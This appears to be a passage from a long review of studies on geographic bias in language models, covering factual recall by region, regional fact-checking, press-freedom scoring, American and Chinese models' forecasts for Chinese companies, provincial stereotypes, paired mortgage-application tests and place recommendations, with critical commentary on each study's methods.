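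For the second audit, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026), Hung asked four larger open-weight models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, about 18 statistics from 2010 to 2023. Hung counted a figure as right if it was within 10% of the recorded value. Of the 35,880 replies, 27.4% were right, 71.8% were wrong figures, and fewer than 0.1% were refusals. The sharp contrast with Llama-3 8B doesn't prove that newer models are less willing to admit ignorance, because the two audits covered different years and the new prompt asked for "a specific numeric value" if the model had one.

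The models scored highest on Africa in this audit, with 35.1% of replies right against 24.4% for Europe. Hung suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers, but the margin scales with the value, allowing an error of 4 on 40 and 1,200 on 12,000. A likelier reason is that some of the statistics, such as the number of AI laws passed in 2023, are zero for many countries, so a model can be right by guessing zero. Hung's other explanation, that Africa faced fewer of the hardest questions, is more convincing. Those questions were about the computing power and size of AI models, and the models got only 1.8% of them right. The database has those values for only a few countries, mainly rich ones and China. Africa still scored higher after Hung adjusted for the broad theme of the question, but the themes mix easy statistics with hard ones, so the result doesn't show that models know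 more about Africa.

Models also tend to guess even when they are allowed not to answer. Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, gave four open-weight models the coordinates of 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. The models could reply "not available", but missing or unusable answers made up less than 2% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified an average of 13.3 of the 20 points per European country and 3.3 per African country. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4.8 and 1.5.

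### Fact-checking by region

How studies score uncertain answers also matters in fact-checking. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, first released in March 2025) tested three models on 600 news statements adapted from *Global-Liar* (2024), with 100 from each of six regions, half of them true. The models had to label each statement true, false or unclear, and Coelho and colleagues scored "unclear" as wrong.

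When the researchers gave the models the article needed to judge each statement, every model was right at least 97% of the time in every region. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the models were not given it, first with only the statement and then with the ability to search Wikipedia.

| Region | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 → 19 | 66 → 24 | 67 → 58 |
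| Middle East | 63 → 26 | 85 → 38 | 76 → 76 |
| Latin America | 60 → 25 | 82 → 40 | 83 → 82 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 → 42 | 87 → 46 | 84 → 85 |
| Europe | 76 → 33 | 92 → 69 | 87 → 87 |
| North America | 75 → 52 | 97 → 74 | 96 → 93 |

Africa has the lowest accuracy throughout. Coelho and colleagues group North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and report that Wikipedia access widened the accuracy gap between North and South. In their figures, the gap grew from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama. But it stayed at 19 for GPT-4o, because accuracy fell by about as much in both groups.

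Most of the fall in accuracy came from more "unclear" verdicts. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o labelled 396 of the 600 statements unclear, up from 184, but its wrong verdicts dropped from 26 to 7. Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude as doing worse than random guessing with Wikipedia, which is misleading because a coin toss would give about 300 wrong verdicts. Llama had the highest accuracy with Wikipedia but also the most wrong verdicts, 95 against Claude's 24. A newsroom with staff to follow up unclear cases might prefer GPT-4o, even though it was the least accurate of the three. These counts combine all regions, so they don't show whether African statements drew more wrong verdicts or only more unclear ones.

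The models scored almost perfectly when given the right article, which shows that they can read a report about Africa as well as one about Europe. A real fact-checking system would first have to find that report, a step the experiment did not include.

### Scores for press freedom

For some questions the best available benchmark is itself a judgement. Reporters Without Borders, a non-profit, compiles the World Press Freedom Index from experts' answers to a survey. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) put 117 of the survey's questions to six models for each of 180 countries. They compared the resulting scores with the 2024 index, which has a 100-point scale.

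All six models scored most countries as less free than the experts did, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT (93% in the paper's abstract). The average shortfall ranged from 5.6 points for DeepSeek to 16.8 for ChatGPT and was larger for freer countries. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that a free press publishes more criticism of its own conditions, so more of it ends up in the training text. A simpler possible explanation is that the models' scores are less spread out than the experts', which would make them underrate the freest countries most, regardless of the training text.

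To test whether a model favours its developer's country, researchers compared the gap between the model's score and the index for that country with the average gap for other countries. If a model scores other countries 15 points too low on average but its home country only 5 points too low, it has a home bias of 10 points, even though it still underrates its home country.

| Model | Home country | Home bias (points) |
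|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 11.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | US | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | US | 8.1 |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 1.9 |

For the sixth model, Mistral, the paper reports a weak positive bias towards France in one place and a negative one in another. The clearest case of bias is DeepSeek, which scored China nearly 20 points above the index. Gemini and Falcon were biased against China, so an index that rated China too low would not explain DeepSeek's score.

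The general shortfall is a disagreement with one group of experts, not strictly an error, and its size might change with a different index. The home bias finding is more robust, because an index that scored every country too generously would affect a model's home and foreign gaps alike.

Afolabi and colleagues found no such advantage in factual recall. The three US-built models they tested scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on US questions than on UK ones. A developer's country may therefore influence a model's judgements more than its knowledge, although the two studies used different models and topics.

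### Distances inside a model

Decoupes and colleagues looked for distortion in how models represent places internally, as well as in their answers. Two of their four indicators are the city names in a model's vocabulary and its ability to match cities to countries. The other two use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Nearby cities should have similar embeddings, so one indicator correlates the distance between embeddings with distance on the map. The other is a distortion index:

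$$\text{GDI} = \frac{1 + D_{\text{sem}}}{1 + D_{\text{geo}}}$$

$D_{\text{sem}}$ is the distance between two cities' embeddings and $D_{\text{geo}}$ is their distance on the map, scaled from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the cities are further apart in the model than on the map. Cities in Africa, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia were unusually isolated in these older or small models.

It is less clear that this distortion makes models worse at practical tasks. Decoupes and colleagues examined published scores for language models that sort disaster tweets by topic. The average score was 0.87 for an earthquake in Ecuador and 0.76 for Hurricane Harvey in the United States, so the models did better on the less well-represented country. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the place. But most place references in the Ecuador tweets named only the country, so the task required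 little of the local knowledge that the models lack.

### Weak records and live search

Every comparison in this section treats the record as correct, but official data are often sparser for poor countries. Nigeria's last completed census was in 2006, so any current population figure is an estimate. Afolabi and colleagues note that World Bank data and national surveys give different fertility rates, so they used one source for each statistic in their 54-country test. A model that gave the other official figure could lose a point for a defensible answer. If official sources differ more often for poor countries, part of a measured gap will come from the data rather than the model. Most of the Nigerian questions avoid this problem by naming the survey.

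Missing data can also distort which questions researchers ask. Hung's figures on businesses' computer security breaches cover 36 countries, most of them European, so researchers cannot use them to test a model's accuracy on such figures for most of the Global South.

Live search might close the gap, but the evidence is incomplete. Afolabi and colleagues tested 2026 models without search. Coelho and colleagues compared regions using a search tool, but their models date from 2024 and the tool covered only Wikipedia. Giving a model the relevant document does not always make it accurate. When the IMF team loaded the *World Economic Outlook* into ChatGPT and asked for G7 growth rates five times, accuracy was 14%, lower than without the document.

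The IMF's system, StatGPT, uses a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. The official database then supplies the published figure, so the model doesn't have to remember or copy a number. This requires statistical agencies to run open, well-documented databases, and countries whose agencies can't afford them could fall further behind. Farming advice that relies on local documents faces the same constraint, because a system can only retrieve what someone has recorded and published. Researchers can test retrieval for Africa with *AfriEconQA* (2026), which has 4,138 questions drawn from 204 World Bank reports on the continent's economies.

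## Company forecasts by American and Chinese models

Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found that ChatGPT 4.1, an American model, gave higher forecasts than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, across 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They call this "foreign bias", as opposed to the home bias of human investors, who tend to hold too many shares from their own country. The result also contrasts with Loaiza and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek scored China's press freedom far above the experts' index.

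The researchers gave each model a company's name and ticker symbol and told it to act as a professional financial analyst and not to use current online data. The model had to predict the share price and the earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for 31 December 2024, and write a short description of the business. The researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. When they repeated the queries a week later, the forecasts were nearly the same.

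The published prompt includes no financial accounts or current share price, so each forecast started from what the model had learned about the company in training. The exercise is therefore partly a test of knowledge.

### The six-month window

A model can seem to forecast an event that its training data already described. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a loan to Kodak. Kodak's shares rose 318% the day after the headline, and a model rated the news as good for the share price with full confidence. But the press covered the surge widely, so the model may have recalled it.

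Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a target date after both models' training data ended. The developers give cutoffs of 30 June 2024 for ChatGPT 4.1 and 31 July 2024 for DeepSeek R1, five to six months before the target date. If those cutoffs are right, neither model could have been trained on the outcome.

The researchers had to trust the developers that the models' training data didn't include the year-end prices. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, when those prices already existed. A second test with a target date of 30 June 2025 avoids that problem for R1, and ChatGPT's price forecasts were still 1.85 RMB higher on average than DeepSeek's. Cao and colleagues don't report which model was more accurate in this second test.

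### The size of the gap

For December 2024, ChatGPT's share price forecasts were on average 2.415 RMB higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.53% of the average actual price of 19.28 RMB. For a company with 100 million shares, a gap of that size would make the two forecasts of its total value differ by about 242 million RMB.

ChatGPT's earnings forecasts were 0.399 RMB per share higher, equal to 68% of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive. The higher forecasts can be called a bias because they were also less accurate. ChatGPT's absolute errors, which ignore the direction of a miss, were 12.3% larger for prices and 67.8% larger for earnings, even though the period favoured optimistic forecasts. The main Shanghai and Shenzhen indices rose by 12.9% and 17.6% in the second half of 2024, as Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) note in slides for a June 2026 investment forum.

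DeepSeek was not accurate either. Zhang (2026), who discussed the paper at the same forum, calculated from the published percentages that DeepSeek missed the share price by an average of 8.83 RMB, more than 40% of the average forecast. ChatGPT therefore missed by an average of about 9.9 RMB. Zhang questions whether investors should use language models to generate forecasts at all, rather than to find and summarise information for people who make the final decision.

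The same calculation for earnings gives DeepSeek an average error of about 2.67 RMB per share, which is odd because actual earnings averaged only about 0.59 RMB. A few very large errors may have inflated the average, or the researchers may have measured the error on another scale. Either way, the 67.8% figure for earnings is less reliable than the one for prices.

### Testing the cause

Cao and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. ChatGPT may lack information about Chinese companies, or ChatGPT and DeepSeek may give different answers from the same information because of their later training or how the prompt is written. The table shows ChatGPT's average forecast minus DeepSeek's under several conditions, in RMB for Chinese companies and dollars for US ones.

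| Condition | Price gap | Gap in earnings per share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | +2.42 | +0.40 | Yes |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 | Yes |
| GPT-5 nano instead of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Online search allowed | +0.53 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 | +0.02 | No |
| 100 invented companies | −0.23 | +0.08 | No |
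| 5,844 US companies | −0.15 | −0.10 | No |

Over the two years to June 2024, the average company in the sample appeared in 26.9 articles in a database of Chinese financial media and 1.7 in a database of US media. For negative news, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper revenue recognition and misleading disclosure. Chinese outlets published many critical articles, while a Google News search found one generic article that didn't mention the letter.

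The researchers measured the gap in negative news for each company as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{C - U}{C + U}$$

where $C$ and $U$ are the numbers of negative articles in Chinese and US media. A company with 14 negative articles in China and one in the US has a gap of 13/15, or 0.87. If all the negative articles are Chinese, the gap is 1. They calculated the gap in positive news in the same way, and then estimated how the difference between the models' price forecasts changed with each gap:

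$$\text{ChatGPT} - \text{DeepSeek} = 0.31 + 2.71 \times \text{negative gap}$$

$$\text{ChatGPT} - \text{DeepSeek} = 4.43 - 5.12 \times \text{positive gap}$$

In the first equation, ChatGPT's forecast is about 3 RMB higher than DeepSeek's when only Chinese media report a company's bad news. In the second, it is about 0.7 RMB lower when only Chinese media report a company's good news.

The reversal makes sense if ChatGPT's forecast stays close to a general expectation when it has little information about a company. Suppose one company is under investigation for fraud and a similar one has just won a large contract, but both stories are reported only in Chinese. A model trained without either story will forecast too high for the first company and too low for the second. An investor could predict the direction of the error only by knowing which news was missing from the training data, and developers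 don't publish that information. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the average optimism in their results as specific to these two models and this market. An abstract of the 2025 version, listed by Harvard Business School, presented the finding simply as greater optimism.

There is evidence of a reversal only for prices. On a third measure, which compares good news with bad, the estimates imply that ChatGPT's price forecast is lower than DeepSeek's for between a tenth and a quarter of the companies. For earnings, none of the equations gives ChatGPT a lower forecast than DeepSeek at any possible value of the news gap, although the paper's introduction describes ChatGPT as relatively pessimistic on both prices and earnings. News coverage also varies with a company's fame and other characteristics, so these correlations alone don't show that missing news causes the difference in forecasts.

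Companies also listed in the US file documents in English and get more attention from American analysts and journalists. For these companies, the difference between the models was about 31% smaller for share prices and 55% smaller for earnings. This fits the explanation that missing information causes the difference, but companies that choose to list abroad may already have been better known.

In the most direct test, both models' prompts included summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company from June 2022 to June 2024. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 RMB and its earnings forecasts by 0.38 RMB per share, leaving no significant gap between the models on either measure. The price estimate is imprecise, and DeepSeek's price forecasts could still have been 2 RMB higher than ChatGPT's. The results for tone conflict. One table shows almost no remaining gap, while another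 implies that ChatGPT's descriptions became much less positive than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's average price forecast changed by only 0.002 RMB. Cao and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information. But the added text may have had little influence on DeepSeek's answers even if the news was new to it. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that models often keep to an initial investment judgement despite evidence against it, though ChatGPT didn't do so here.

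The experiment shows that Chinese news can correct ChatGPT's forecasts, which is strong evidence for the missing-information explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the news mattered. The articles may have supplied recent prices and profits as well as bad news, and recent figures would also improve forecasts based on an outdated share price. Adding only articles about prices and profits to one set of prompts, and only articles about misconduct to another, would help separate these effects.

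For 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, the two models' forecasts did not differ significantly. The estimated difference in price forecasts is precise enough to rule out a gap of 2.4 RMB. If ChatGPT simply responded more favourably to Chinese names, its forecasts should have been higher for these companies too.

Zhang asks how a model can produce a meaningful forecast for a company when no information about it exists, and whether this suggests that forecasts for real companies don't depend on company information either. That doesn't necessarily follow, because both models could have a similar default for unknown companies and move away from it when they know more. Zhang also asks where the invented companies' financial data came from. Wang and colleagues' slides describe the companies as real ones relabelled with fictitious names, which suggests that the data came from the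 real companies. The test still covers only the effect of a name, so a model that is neutral about an unknown Chinese company could be too optimistic about one it partly knows.

DeepSeek's forecasts for US companies didn't differ significantly from ChatGPT's, even though DeepSeek is the foreign model here. Cao and colleagues suggest that both models learned from plentiful English-language coverage, and that DeepSeek may also have learned from ChatGPT's outputs, as press reports have alleged.

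The two models can make similar forecasts on average and still differ in how well they analyse American news. *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, a 2025 paper that used Wall Street Journal articles to predict the US stock market, found that ChatGPT had predictive power and DeepSeek did worse. That task differs from the one Cao and colleagues studied, and they do not report the models' errors for US companies.

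The remaining rows of the table mostly support the missing-information explanation. Online search removed 78% of the price gap, less than giving the models a complete set of relevant articles did. Writing the prompt in Mandarin removed more than a third, so the prompt's language has some effect. With GPT-5 nano, a smaller and newer OpenAI model, over two-thirds of the price gap remained, but less than half of the earnings gap did.

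### One pair of models

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) explains geopolitical bias differently. Based on tests of 14 models, it concludes that preferences between countries come from later training, not the original training text, and that the language of the prompt can strengthen or weaken them. Both findings can be true, because a preference between countries is different from a forecast about a company. The remedies differ, however, since more Chinese news in the training data would help with missing facts, while correcting a preference acquired in later training would require changes to that stage.

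Zhang proposes another explanation, that ChatGPT is less well calibrated for Chinese companies because fewer of its users are Chinese. Neither the paper nor the slides test this. The news experiment showed that information removes the bias, which makes Zhang's explanation less likely to be the full one but doesn't prove that a lack of information caused the bias.

Zhang also objects to the comparison with home bias. Studies of home bias usually compare how the same investor treats domestic and foreign shares, while Cao and colleagues compare two models' forecasts for the same shares. A closer parallel would be to test whether ChatGPT is more optimistic about Chinese companies than about American ones, after allowing for differences between the companies. Without that test, "foreign bias" describes a difference between ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the evidence that ChatGPT is the more biased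 of the two is its larger errors.

The evidence also covers only one American developer, one Chinese developer and forecasts made as of mid-2024. Zhang asks for tests of other models and dates. The additional test of GPT-5 nano only partly meets that request, because the model comes from the same American developer, OpenAI. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes the result as a tendency of "U.S.-trained models", which is broader than the evidence supports.

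### A possible effect on human analysts

Cao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in analysts' earnings forecasts before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They measured optimism as the forecast minus actual earnings, divided by the share price. After the release, US-based analysts' optimism about Chinese companies rose by 0.4% of the share price relative to that of China-based analysts. For a share priced at 19.28 RMB, this equals about 0.08 RMB of earnings.

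The shift is relative, since both groups became less optimistic about Chinese companies after ChatGPT's release, but the US-based analysts' optimism fell less. The shift was larger where more of the bad news was available in China, and smaller or reversed where more of the good news was available there, as with ChatGPT's price forecasts.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they don't know which analysts used AI, and because other events could have affected the two groups differently. They found no significant shift for US companies, but this adds little support, since that estimate is far less precise than the one for Chinese companies and can't rule out a shift of the same size.

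### The same claim in different markets

A model's judgement can also change when the information stays the same. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models whether each of 144 financial claims from the fact-checking site Snopes was true or false. They then repeated the questions after telling the model that it was, for instance, a retail investor in mainland China or a company owner in the United States. The scenarios covered six markets and three roles.

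Liu and colleagues measured the effect as a change in the F1 score, which combines the share of true claims that a model labels "true" with the share of its "true" labels that are correct. Scenarios set in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region generally lowered the score for true claims, while American ones mostly raised it. Among retail investors, scenarios set in the United Arab Emirates caused the largest changes. Larger models' scores generally changed less.

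Only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so a few verdicts can change a model's F1 score substantially. A model that accepts 15 of the true claims and five false ones has an F1 score of 0.70. If it rejected one more true claim, its score would fall to 0.67. Averaging 22 models reduces the noise from individual models, but not the noise from having so few true claims, because every model judged the same ones.

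The scenarios also differ in more than region. The American retail investor responds to "claims of guaranteed profits", the European one faces strict regulation and a conservative investment culture, and the Chinese one is influenced by policy changes and social media. These descriptions could alter a verdict even without a place name. The test therefore shows that regional descriptions affect judgements of the same claim, but isolating the effect of place would require a version that changes only the name.

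### What investors and companies could gain or lose

The main danger for investors is relying on a model that lacks local news. They could pay too much for a company whose troubles are reported only in the local press, or pass over a company whose successes are reported only there. If a model's assessment of a news report changes with the investor's region, it could also lead someone in Shanghai to dismiss a true report that the same model would accept for someone in New York.

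AI can also give investors information they would otherwise miss. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price* (Da, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied Chinese companies whose shares trade both in mainland China and in Hong Kong. The mainland shares usually cost more, partly because censorship keeps some negative news from mainland investors. After China approved its first public chatbots in August 2023, this premium fell by 4.8% for 33 companies with large overseas operations, relative to 33 similar companies with smaller ones. It fell more for companies with more negative coverage abroad.

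China blocks almost half the websites that Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, used in a separate check to answer questions about these companies. Da and colleagues studied a single event and did not observe individual investors using chatbots, but their results suggest that AI can narrow an information gap when it has access to the missing sources.

The effect on a company with little coverage depends on what the model has missed. If enough investors relied on such forecasts, a company with hidden problems could raise money too cheaply for a while, at its investors' expense, and a sound company could find it harder to raise money. Lee and colleagues found that most models favor large companies, which may put small ones at a further disadvantage.

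A model that forecasts a high share price for a company won't necessarily recommend its products. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini models strongly favoured US entities when making recommendations, with odds ratios near or above seven. DeepSeek's preference was weaker. ChatGPT could therefore overvalue a Chinese company as an investment, and the company could still lose customers to American competitors that ChatGPT recommends more often.

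Cao and colleagues advise investors to add local-language sources and compare models trained in different countries. Comparing models has limits, because two models can agree and both be wrong, as the large errors of both ChatGPT and DeepSeek suggest. Wang and colleagues add that companies may need to manage how they appear in foreign sources. Publishing accounts and regulatory news in English would make them easier for foreign models to find, but a company with bad news to hide has little reason to publish it.

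## Experiments that change only the place in an economic decision

The market scenarios in *Same Claim, Different Judgment* changed an investor's region along with the rules, habits and news around it. A stricter experiment keeps the person, request or case the same and changes only the place. If the answer then shifts in the same direction across many cases, the place is the cause.

In a 2004 field experiment described in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Bertrand and Mullainathan found that identical résumés received 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under African American ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts this design to language models, with 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differ only in name. The same design can test for geographic bias by changing a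 province or postcode instead of a name.

In one prompt from a study of Chinese provinces, a university can recommend only one of two students for an exchange programme. The students have the same grades, language skills and research experience, but Student A is from Gansu, a poor inland province, and Student B is from Zhejiang, a rich coastal one. A second prompt swaps the provinces, and a model that picks the student from Zhejiang both times is choosing by province. The swap is needed because the order of the options can also have a large effect on the choice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which order preferences and ties rivalled the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure.

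### Stereotypes and choices across Chinese provinces

Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, tested three Chinese and three American models on all 34 of China's provincial-level regions. The models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were current in July 2026.

The researchers began by asking for each model's "default impression" of a region's residents, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four traits measured warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four measured competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). Psychologists separate the two because people often rate a group high on one and low on the other. The models' ratings showed the same pattern, with warmth and competence negatively correlated in all six models, although the correlation was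 not statistically significant in GPT-5.4. DeepSeek, for example, rated residents of Beijing 4.5 for intelligence and 2.5 for caring, and residents of Tibet 2.0 for intelligence and 4.5 for caring.

Di and colleagues then set nine forced choices about education, work and social life, such as whom to trust with an important matter. They compared each region with each of the other 33 in both orders and scored it by the share of those 66 comparisons it won.

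The spread of these scores shows how firmly a model ranks the regions. Random choices would give a standard deviation of about 0.06 in a single run, and a perfectly consistent ranking of 34 regions would give 0.30. The observed values ran from 0.21 to 0.30. The researchers ran every question five times at default settings, which normally leave some randomness in the answers, so weak preferences would have left the scores close to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5 differentiated least between regions in its ratings but was one of the two most decisive models in its choices, so a model that rates regions similarly can still favor some of them when it has to choose.

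Di and colleagues compared the results for the 31 mainland regions with official 2024 statistics. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the six models.

| Model's score | Regional GDP | Income per person | Broadband subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.33 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Competence | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Education choices | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Work choices | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
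| Social choices | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.76 between work choices and GDP is not evidence about hiring, because the work prompts ask which of two adults, identified only by region, is more likely to have a certain job. The jobs include cleaner and delivery courier as well as physician and investment manager. The work score averages all of them, so being picked as the likelier courier raises a region's score as much as being picked as the likelier physician.

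GDP and broadband subscriptions are also regional totals, which grow with population. Henan's GDP is larger than Beijing's, although its income per person is little more than a third of Beijing's. The models' work choices follow these two totals more closely than income. This may be because the models picked the larger province, on the faulty logic that it has more workers of every kind. If they had instead linked rich provinces to prestigious jobs and poor ones to menial jobs, the two patterns would have partly cancelled out in the average.

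The education and social choices are better evidence of unequal treatment, because most of those prompts state that the two people are otherwise identical. Both sets of choices correlate most strongly with income per person. In education, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.84 for five models and almost zero for the sixth, GLM-5.2.

Prompt language made little difference to the stereotypes. When Di and colleagues repeated the ratings in English instead of Chinese, GLM-5.2 gave lower ratings overall, but every model ranked the regions in a similar order in both languages, with correlations of at least 0.75. They did not repeat the choices in English. The developer's country also mattered little, since American and Chinese models largely agreed on which provinces' residents seem competent (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

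### One mortgage application, two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from five US states that lenders had denied in 2023. Each model saw two versions of each application. One gave facts about the actual neighbourhood, which was majority Black, majority Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The other substituted a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with nearly the same relative income. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

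The analysis depends on the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose a model is given 1,000 pairs. It denies both versions in 300 pairs and approves both in 520. In 150 it denies only the minority-neighbourhood version, and in 30 only the White-neighbourhood one. It therefore denies 45% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 33% of the White-neighbourhood ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. McNemar's test shows that a split of 150 to 30 could not easily arise by chance.

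Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version clearly more often. The largest gap, 20.6 points, was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version 54.7% of the time and the other version 34.0% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also tried instructing the models to avoid bias. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

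| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model. A milder request for fair decisions under US credit law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points.

Mistral looks almost neutral in this table, but its reasons for denial differed by neighbourhood. Among New York applications that it denied in both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and White-neighbourhood versions, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the White ones. "Other" gives an applicant little to act on, unlike a reason such as "insufficient cash". Llama-Open-Finance, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in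 seven of 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompt contained no credit history.

The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood without naming a place, so the experiment shows how models react to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, not to an address or postcode. The applications lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file. Agarwal and colleagues also note that they did not use each model's own prompt format, which could affect how well the models followed the instructions against bias.

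### Hiring, migration and pay

Evidence on hiring by country is harder to interpret. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared anonymised job interviews from India and the UK. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the Indian transcripts median scores of 2 to 2.75 on hireability and related measures, and the UK ones 2.75 to 3.25. But the transcripts came from different people giving different answers, so the gap could reflect a bias against Indian ways of speaking, a real difference in the answers, or both. An experiment to test the effect of country alone would keep each transcript the same and change only the stated country.

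Place does not always affect a model's decision, and when it does, the effect does not always count against people from poorer countries. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models chose between immigration applicants who differed in several ways at once, and most countries of origin had no statistically significant effect. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) reports that, in another simulation, large proprietary models favoured researchers who appeared disadvantaged. One difference is that the immigration prompts also gave each applicant's education, skills and reason for moving, whereas the Chinese work prompts gave models nothing but place to judge by.

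*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what salary a person should request in a negotiation, varying the person but setting every job in Denver. The paper explains that an earlier study had used the San Francisco Bay Area, where technology salaries are unusually high. Keeping the location fixed makes sense because salaries legitimately differ between places, so varying it would have mixed differences in local wages with bias towards the person.

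### When place is a legitimate reason

A place can be relevant to a decision because it carries information about wages, prices, laws or distances. Whether a model may use that information depends on the decision and on what the prompt already states. An experiment on pay can separate the effect of the job's location from the effect of the applicant's home by varying the two independently.

| Applicant's home | Job in Zurich | Job in Lisbon |
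|---|---|---|
| Zurich | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| Lisbon | €82,000 | €27,000 |

The difference between the columns may be legitimate, since Zurich has higher wages and prices, but the difference between the rows is not, because the job, its location and the applicant's qualifications are the same. Judging the size of the column difference still requires a benchmark, such as official wage statistics. If these showed that Zurich wages for this job were 2.5 times those in Lisbon, the model's ratio of about three would be too high, and a worker in Lisbon who followed its advice could ask for too little.

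Researchers can also put the relevant local fact into the prompt. If a model offers less in one city because it assumes rents are low there, stating the same rent for both cities should close the gap. Any gap that remains needs another explanation. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they matched neighbourhoods on income. The models still cited collateral, meaning the home that secures the loan, more often for minority neighbourhoods. A home's value depends on its location, but both versions of the prompt gave the loan as the same share of that value.

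A place can be a useful predictor and still be an unacceptable reason for a decision. Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi (2024), in *Spatial Fairness*, point out that mortgage and insurance systems increasingly use location, which correlates with legally protected characteristics such as race and national origin. A lender that used postcodes to predict default could therefore end up sorting applicants by race without recording their race. An experiment can show that a model still reacts to location after researchers have accounted for income and prices, but whether a lender may use that remaining effect is a question of law and ethics.

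By these standards, the exchange-student prompt leaves no legitimate reason to favour a province. There could be a legitimate reason when the question is who is likelier to be an accountant, because provinces differ in their mix of jobs. Answers to that question should be compared with a labour survey showing how common the occupation is in each province. The correlation with GDP is a poor substitute.

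### Where to move and what to buy

When a model makes recommendations, the place is often in its answer rather than in the question. In *Unequal Opportunities*, Dudy, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to recommend US cities and towns for moving, tourism or starting a business. They based the prompts on real Reddit posts, reproduced in their supplementary material. One poster wanted to open a coffee bookstore somewhere in Oregon, and another wanted an affordable Ohio town with nature trails. Shorter versions of the prompts left out most of the personal details.

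The researchers compared the recommended places on race, poverty, unemployment, income, rent and other characteristics. They found consistent demographic biases and warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which recommendations widen existing economic gaps. This is plausible because a town that chatbots never mention could lose visitors, new residents and businesses. But the experiment measured only recommendations, so it does not show that anyone moved or that a town lost income.

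Such an effect would also depend on how concentrated the recommendations are, which is hard to measure. Dudy and colleagues use the Theil index, a measure of inequality, to show how unevenly a model's mentions are spread over the towns it names. The index would be 0, meaning perfect equality, both for a model that named the same five towns equally often and for one that named 100 different towns once each. Their other measure, the share of mentions that go to the top five towns, would be 100% for the first model and 5% for the second.

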